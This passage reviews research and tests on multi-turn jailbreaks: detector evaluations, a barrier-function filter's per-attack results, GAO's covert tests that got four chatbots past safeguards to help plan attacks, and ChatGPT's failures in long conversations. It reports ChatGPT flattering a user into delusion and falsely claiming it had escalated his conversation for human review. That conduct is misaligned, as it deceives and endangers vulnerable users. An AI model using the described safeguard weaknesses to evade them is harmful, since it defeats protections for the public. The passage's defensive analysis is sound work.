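| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages and replies | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because both versions use the same encoder and training data. Averaging the summaries lowers detection by 16.5 percentage points and raises false alarms. This suggests that relations between messages matter, as the staging view predicts. But averaging also dilutes a single suspicious message in a long harmless conversation, and the test included such attacks, so part of the loss is unrelated to staging.

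The trained detector's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is less meaningful, because a detector can learn the style of the test conversations from similar training data, while a model with only instructions can't. Hu and colleagues describe the test as outside the training distribution, and they removed conversations whose opening, ending or full text matched the training data. But the training and test sets still contained the same types of attack and shared several sources of harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues also generated about 55% of the test attacks themselves.

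The results also come from complete conversations, leaving out only the chatbot's last reply, which the detector would have to act before in order to prevent. The 92.1% detection rate therefore doesn't show how many attacks the detector would stop before the chatbot disclosed something harmful. Hu and colleagues define a measure for this, the first turn at which the score crosses the threshold, but their main results don't use it.

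The detector is also limited to 24 messages, or about twelve turns, and drops the earliest messages when a conversation grows longer. By the end of a fifty-turn conversation, it has dropped the first 38 turns. The "long conversations" in the title are therefore short compared with many real ones, and the test included some conversations with up to 102 messages and replies.

### When length passes for a sign of attack

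A detector that uses the whole conversation can easily learn to rely on the conversation's length, as Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and tried to use each conversation's path to predict which attacks would succeed.

To describe the path, they converted every message and reply into a vector *v*, so that a conversation became a series of points. One of their measures is the total distance travelled:

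*L* = ‖*v*₂ − *v*₁‖ + ‖*v*₃ − *v*₂‖ + … + ‖*v*ₙ − *v*ₙ₋₁‖

Other measures describe how directly the conversation moved away from its starting point, or when it made unusual jumps. A simple classifier using all these measures reached an AUC of 0.991, meaning it almost always ranked a successful attack above a failed one.

Nearly all of this came from conversation length. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas a failed attack continued to the limit of eight. The classifier only had to distinguish short conversations from long ones. Removing the number of turns from its inputs made no difference, because *L* grows with every message and so contains almost the same information.

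Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was still 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on the six-turn conversations and fell to chance when the last two turns were missing. So the early part of the path predicts the outcome, but only weakly. Of the attacks that the classifier predicted would succeed, about 30% did, compared with 22% of all attacks in this set.

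Even this remaining signal doesn't show that the method can detect attacks. The dataset contains no harmless conversations, so the classifier learned only to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and all of them were Crescendo attacks. The paper's advice to report results both with and without equal lengths is more useful, since the gap between the two shows how much a detector depends on length.

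Hu and colleagues did not report such a comparison, although they were aware of the problem. They included 278 harmless conversations of more than 20 messages and replies as a check, but gave no separate false-alarm rate for them. The detector wrongly flagged about 230 harmless conversations in total, or 2.8%, and most of these could have been among the 278 long ones.

Hu and colleagues' analysis of the detector's attention has the same weakness. The detector gave late positions up to 16 times as much weight in attacks as in harmless conversations, which they interpret as a learned ability to detect escalation. But many of the harmless conversations were too short to have late positions, which could produce a similar pattern. Comparing only conversations of the same length would separate the two explanations.

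Conversation length can mislead a detector in either direction, depending on how researchers collect their data. In the PsychoPass data, a short conversation indicates a successful attack, whereas a long one indicates an attack in a dataset that combines long synthetic attacks with short everyday chats. A detector trained on such a combined dataset could flag anyone who uses a chatbot for an hour.

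### The neural barrier function: strong on two attacks, weak on most

In control engineering, a barrier function gives each state of a machine a number that shows whether the state is within safe limits. *Steering dialogue dynamics for robustness against multi-turn jailbreaking attacks* (Hanjiang Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to conversations. Its neural barrier function represents the conversation as a point that moves with every turn and checks its path against a learned boundary around the safe region. For the quiz chatbot, an early question about history should be well inside the boundary, and each narrower question should move the conversation closer to it.

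Miah and colleagues included this filter in their comparison of defences. The last column gives the Defense Robustness Index from the first section, which is the increase in the attacker's cost per success.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with barrier function | Increase in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 31.3 times |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 6.5 times |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 1.7 times |
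| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 1.5 times |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 1.2 times |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 1.2 times |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 1.1 times |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | |

Few of these results are close to the 50.6% average. The filter stopped nearly all ICON attacks, which the models with extra refusal training handled badly, but X-Teaming failed on only six more of the 120 goals with the filter than with no defence. With the filter, the chatbot fully answered 87.5% of harmless prompts, about as many as with X-Guard.

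The filter probably failed to recognise most of the X-Teaming and Chain-of-Attacks conversations. Both attacks make repeated attempts, so they could have kept trying until one conversation got past the filter, but that should have taken far more effort, and their effort per success rose by only 10% to 20%. Miah and colleagues also conclude that the boundary the filter learned transfers to some styles of attack but not others.

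Its strengths could still complement those of Red-Queen-Guard, which cut X-Teaming's success rate to 30.8% but let ICON succeed on 80.0% of goals. If a combined system did as well on each attack as the better of the two, the average attack success rate would be about 27%, lower than for any single defence compared with TRACE. But the combined system would probably also refuse more harmless prompts than either defence alone, and Miah and colleagues did not test combinations.

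### Goals split across conversations

All five detectors score one conversation at a time. If the quiz contestant asks for the century today and the country tomorrow in a new conversation, each detector has no record of the first question. THRD's permanent refusal ends with the conversation, and Corll's check for near-identical messages compares only consecutive messages within it.

The dispute about staging affects how serious this gap is. An attack that depends on built-up context loses it in a new conversation, unless the user supplies it again or the chatbot has a memory that carries over, while an attack that works by repetition is unaffected by starting over. If Yang and colleagues are right, a detector limited to one conversation can't count many of the attempts that matter, however well it analyses that conversation.

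Dividing a task is different from both because the user may need only the separate answers, which they can combine without the chatbot's help. None of the experiments with these detectors tested this case. To test it, researchers would need sets of conversations that look harmless individually but together achieve a harmful goal, as well as equally long histories from ordinary users with a lasting interest in a sensitive subject.

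A detector could link conversations through the user's account, but its false alarms would then add up over months, as a per-message classifier's do over the turns of a conversation. The operator would also have to store information about past conversations, and an attacker could still use several accounts or different chatbots.

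## Deployed chatbots: the 2026 GAO tests and ChatGPT's long conversations

Almost all the experiments described so far tested one defence at a time, often on a small open model. Commercial chatbots use several layers of defence together, and in 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get past all the layers at once.

### Four covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for the US Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks, without telling the companies. Their report (GAO-27-108814) is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, got past them, and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of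 testing. They used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series.

All four chatbots refused some requests. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that two platforms also removed parts of the chat history, and one suspended an investigator's account. The removals came after the chatbots had given the information, and GAO could not determine whether they were safety measures or errors. The suspension came after testing had ended. These late checks did not stop the investigators, who needed only half a day, though they might hinder a user who needs weeks.

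One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. GAO's Kevin Walsh recalls in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the company counted about a third of the replies as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh said this almost showed off the safeguards, except that the investigators still got what they wanted.

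These proportions count each reply separately. The useful information could have come from a few exceptions lost in rounding to thirds, or from answers that looked benign individually. With 300 prompts, even a 1% chance of success on each would probably have produced at least one success.

### How much four tests can show

GAO ran one test per platform. It randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios and concealed which chatbot produced which results, so readers cannot use the report to rank the companies. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests captured only one point in time.

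The investigators succeeded on all four platforms. If skilled investigators with half a day had a 50% chance of success on a typical platform, this would happen only about 6% of the time, so the true chance was probably higher, at least for these scenarios and the chatbot versions available that spring. That chance can't be compared with the attack success rates in earlier sections, because those tests mostly allowed a handful of conversations per goal.

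The tests also provide little evidence about gradual escalation in particular, because it was one of several methods the investigators used and GAO withheld the prompts. A chatbot might have resisted escalation and given in to another method.

The tests also do not show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already find. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison with someone working without a chatbot. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered any advantage in speed outside the scope of its investigation. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. They judged the results "largely viable", despite some errors, but did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

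The results are therefore good evidence that a determined user could get past the combined safeguards, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous that was. GAO had already concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed to its usage policy and its checks before release. Anthropic wrote that it uses several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. It also asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Without the prompts, a company can't easily tell which layer failed.

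SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, argued that the investigators' paid US accounts posed less risk than free or foreign accounts, and that its moderation varies by account. This can reduce false alarms for ordinary customers, but payment alone is a weak reason to relax a safeguard because people with bad intentions can also pay.

OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It took the requests that had produced 325 responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK points out that this was OpenAI's own assessment and that the GAO report contains no independent verification of it. According to FedScoop, OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies, and Astra refused the requests behind them.

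If those three were among the 325, OpenAI considers more than 99% of the responses acceptable, but GAO maintains that ChatGPT ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. Both could be right if individually acceptable answers added up to something harmful, or if GAO applied a stricter standard. OpenAI also complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators contributed, which makes the disagreement hard to settle from outside.

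A replay is easier for a chatbot to withstand than a new attack. The investigators wrote their messages in response to an older model's answers, and a replay sends the same messages in order even if Astra refuses. The investigators could have changed their approach after a refusal. The result shows that Astra handles those requests better, but a fair test would let the investigators try again.

### ADVERSA: most successes came at once

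Scoring every reply can give some idea of when in a conversation safeguards fail. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 this way. Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write the attacker's messages and gave it five harmful goals. It had one conversation of up to ten rounds with each target for each goal, 15 in all. The same three target models then judged every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full help). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges scored the same reply 4 or 5.

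Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. In the fourth, the chatbot refused at first, then gave in when the attacker presented the request differently in the second round. In the other 11 conversations, the scores mostly settled at refusal by rounds six to ten.

The attacker therefore succeeded in about 20% of first rounds but only about 1% of later ones. If the rate had stayed at 20%, about ten of the 12 conversations that continued past the first round would have succeeded by the tenth, but only one did. The rate may have fallen because some goals were nearly impossible from the start, or because the models became more cautious after repeated suspicious requests. Owiredu-Ashley considers the second explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

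The attacker may also have been bad at building up an attack over several messages. It had been trained only on single attack messages, and in three rounds it refused to write an attack at all. In earlier trials with 30 rounds, it gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 and began thanking the chatbot for its thoughtful insights. This resembles the instruction drift described earlier, but because it happens in the attacker, it weakens the attack and makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

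With one conversation per combination, chance also plays a large part. If the 15 conversations are treated as a random sample, four failures are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 55%. Claude failed twice and the other two models once each, a difference too small to rank them. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them.

### How reliable were the judges?

All three judges gave each of the four successful replies a 4 or 5. They disagreed mainly about whether a reply was a flat refusal or a refusal that acknowledged the topic, which doesn't affect the attack success rate. In several other rounds, however, a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel, which is a good reason to use more than one.

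Owiredu-Ashley compared the three judge models with each other and not with human experts, so their agreement could reflect a mistake that all three tend to make. Each model also graded its own replies along with its competitors', and there were too few conversations to tell whether this made its grading more lenient or harsher.

A more serious problem for staged conversations is that the judges received the harmful goal and the latest reply but none of the earlier rounds. If a chatbot had revealed the harmful material in pieces, each reply might have scored 3, for general information that nobody could act on, and the attack would have counted as a failure. ADVERSA could therefore miss the successes that distinguish staging from repeated attempts.

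ADVERSA's finding that refusals hardened over ten rounds also shouldn't be extended to long conversations in general. Its conversations filled up with suspicious requests and refusals, both of which make another refusal more likely, whereas ordinary long conversations fill up with friendly replies.

### Escalation without an attacker

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long time, give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

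The statement gives no failure rates or cause. It is still valuable evidence, because OpenAI can observe a deployed product with all its layers and has little reason to invent such a weakness. OpenAI also reported that when ChatGPT showed content it should have blocked, the usual reason was that a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

This kind of escalation can happen without anyone planning it. The user may be in distress and have no forbidden goal, and the chatbot's own replies may make the situation worse. An intent detector would then have little to detect, because the user isn't hiding anything. A useful check would have to examine what the chatbot is encouraging.

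### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a new form of mathematics. ChatGPT also told him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Fortune (2025) reports that he broke free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Gemini may have helped because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him, but it was also a different model, which could also explain the difference.

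Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts from Brooks and analysed more than a million words of them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's messages repeatedly triggered safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

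The percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, TechCrunch reported in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about five percentage points, too small to explain such high figures. The larger uncertainty is how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. Many harmless replies agree with the user, and a classifier that flagged half of them would raise too many false alarms to be useful, even if it flagged 85% of the messages to Brooks.

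Most of the messages in the sample were suspicious on their own, unlike the steps of a staged conversation, so even a detector with a narrow scope could have raised many flags within a day. The classifiers also examined the chatbot's replies, which a filter on user messages does not check.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

Adler ran the classifiers himself, months after Brooks's conversation, so his results show that OpenAI could have detected the problem, not that it received a warning and ignored it. In a New York Times investigation excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

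When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it assured him that it had sent the matter for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability and can't detect whether an automatic flag exists. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts, so the company no longer needed a classifier to learn of the problem. The support team replied with an explanation of how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, followed by more generic messages.

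Better detection would not have helped with that second failure, nor would it settle what a company should do when it detects a danger. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of an 18-year-old who carried out a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had earlier deactivated the attacker's account over discussions of gun violence but decided not to inform the police, although alarmed employees urged it to.

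False alarms make these decisions difficult. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of the other messages would produce more false alarms than correct flags. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a more careful reply or a hotline number, but it is hardly acceptable if a flag leads to a police visit.

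In August 2025, OpenAI said that, after human review, it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. In a more recent account of its enforcement, OpenAI says it aims to revoke a user's access immediately, including through their other accounts, when it finds an offence that warrants a ban.

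### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, which interrupt the conversation but don't make the next answer safer. A week after its August statement, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. In October, it reported that it had updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians.

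*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes an update that lets ChatGPT use safety context from earlier conversations. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model can write a short factual note, called a "safety summary", for ChatGPT to use later. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. At launch, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

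A case in the Mother Jones investigation shows why this scope could matter. A student accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, who has pleaded not guilty, had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages over the previous year. Dozens of his conversations revealed suicidal thoughts or a preoccupation with extremist violence, and ChatGPT repeatedly suggested crisis hotlines. On the morning of the shooting, it answered his questions in detail, including some that would have been unremarkable from another user.

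### What the measurements mean

OpenAI has published several measurements of these changes. The October figures in the table below are rates of acceptable behaviour. The May figures are improvements in the rate of safe responses, and OpenAI gave no starting rates for them. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, the last column gives the highest starting rate each improvement allows, assuming the improvements are relative. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these maximums would be lower.

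| Date | Difficult test conversations | Reported result | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | 91%, up from 77% | (77%, as reported) |
| October 2025 | Long conversations | over 95% "reliability" | not known |
| May 2026 | Long conversation, suicide and self-harm | improved by 50% | 67% |
| May 2026 | Long conversation, harm to others | improved by 16% | 86% |
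| May 2026 | Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | improved by 39% | 72% |
| May 2026 | Several conversations, harm to others | improved by 52% | 66% |

By October 2025, OpenAI was claiming over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm, yet before the changes of May 2026 the safe-response rate in such conversations was at most 67%. The figures probably differ because the tests measured different things. OpenAI illustrates the October result with conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm, so the final request is openly dangerous. The May tests used conversations in which an ordinary-looking request becomes dangerous only in light of what came before.

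All of these conversations were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe everyday use. They also depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good answer. Clinicians who rated responses for the October update agreed 71–77% of the time. Random labelling would give 50% agreement if good and bad answers were equally common. A gain of a few points in these rates would therefore mean little, but a rise from 77% to 91% is harder to dismiss.

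Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for neither describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges nor committing to regular updates. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these. That makes it hard to track progress from one announcement to the next, even if every figure is accurate.

OpenAI also had the safety summaries rated, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a summary can carry over into later conversations. If a summary recorded a novelist's research as a personal plan, for example, the novelist might get guarded answers without knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference between everyday chats with and without summaries, but that test could easily miss the few people whose summaries were wrong.

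### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute independently tested some of the newer safeguards. It tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI's 18 August 2026 release of ChatGPT for Teens, which alerts parents to dangerous conversations. According to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), the institute found that the chatbot missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made across the mental health conditions tested.

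The institute also set up more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts and entered explicit prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. None of the accounts generated a notification in sessions of up to an hour. OpenAI replied that notifications start only three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media said this applied to only some of its accounts.

The notifications may be missing because ChatGPT didn't recognise the danger, or because it did and OpenAI's software didn't send the message. Four notifications arrived during the broader testing, all from accounts with longer conversation histories. The three-hour delay could explain this, but so could a detector that reacts only after accumulating evidence. Such a detector would be least reliable for a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis.
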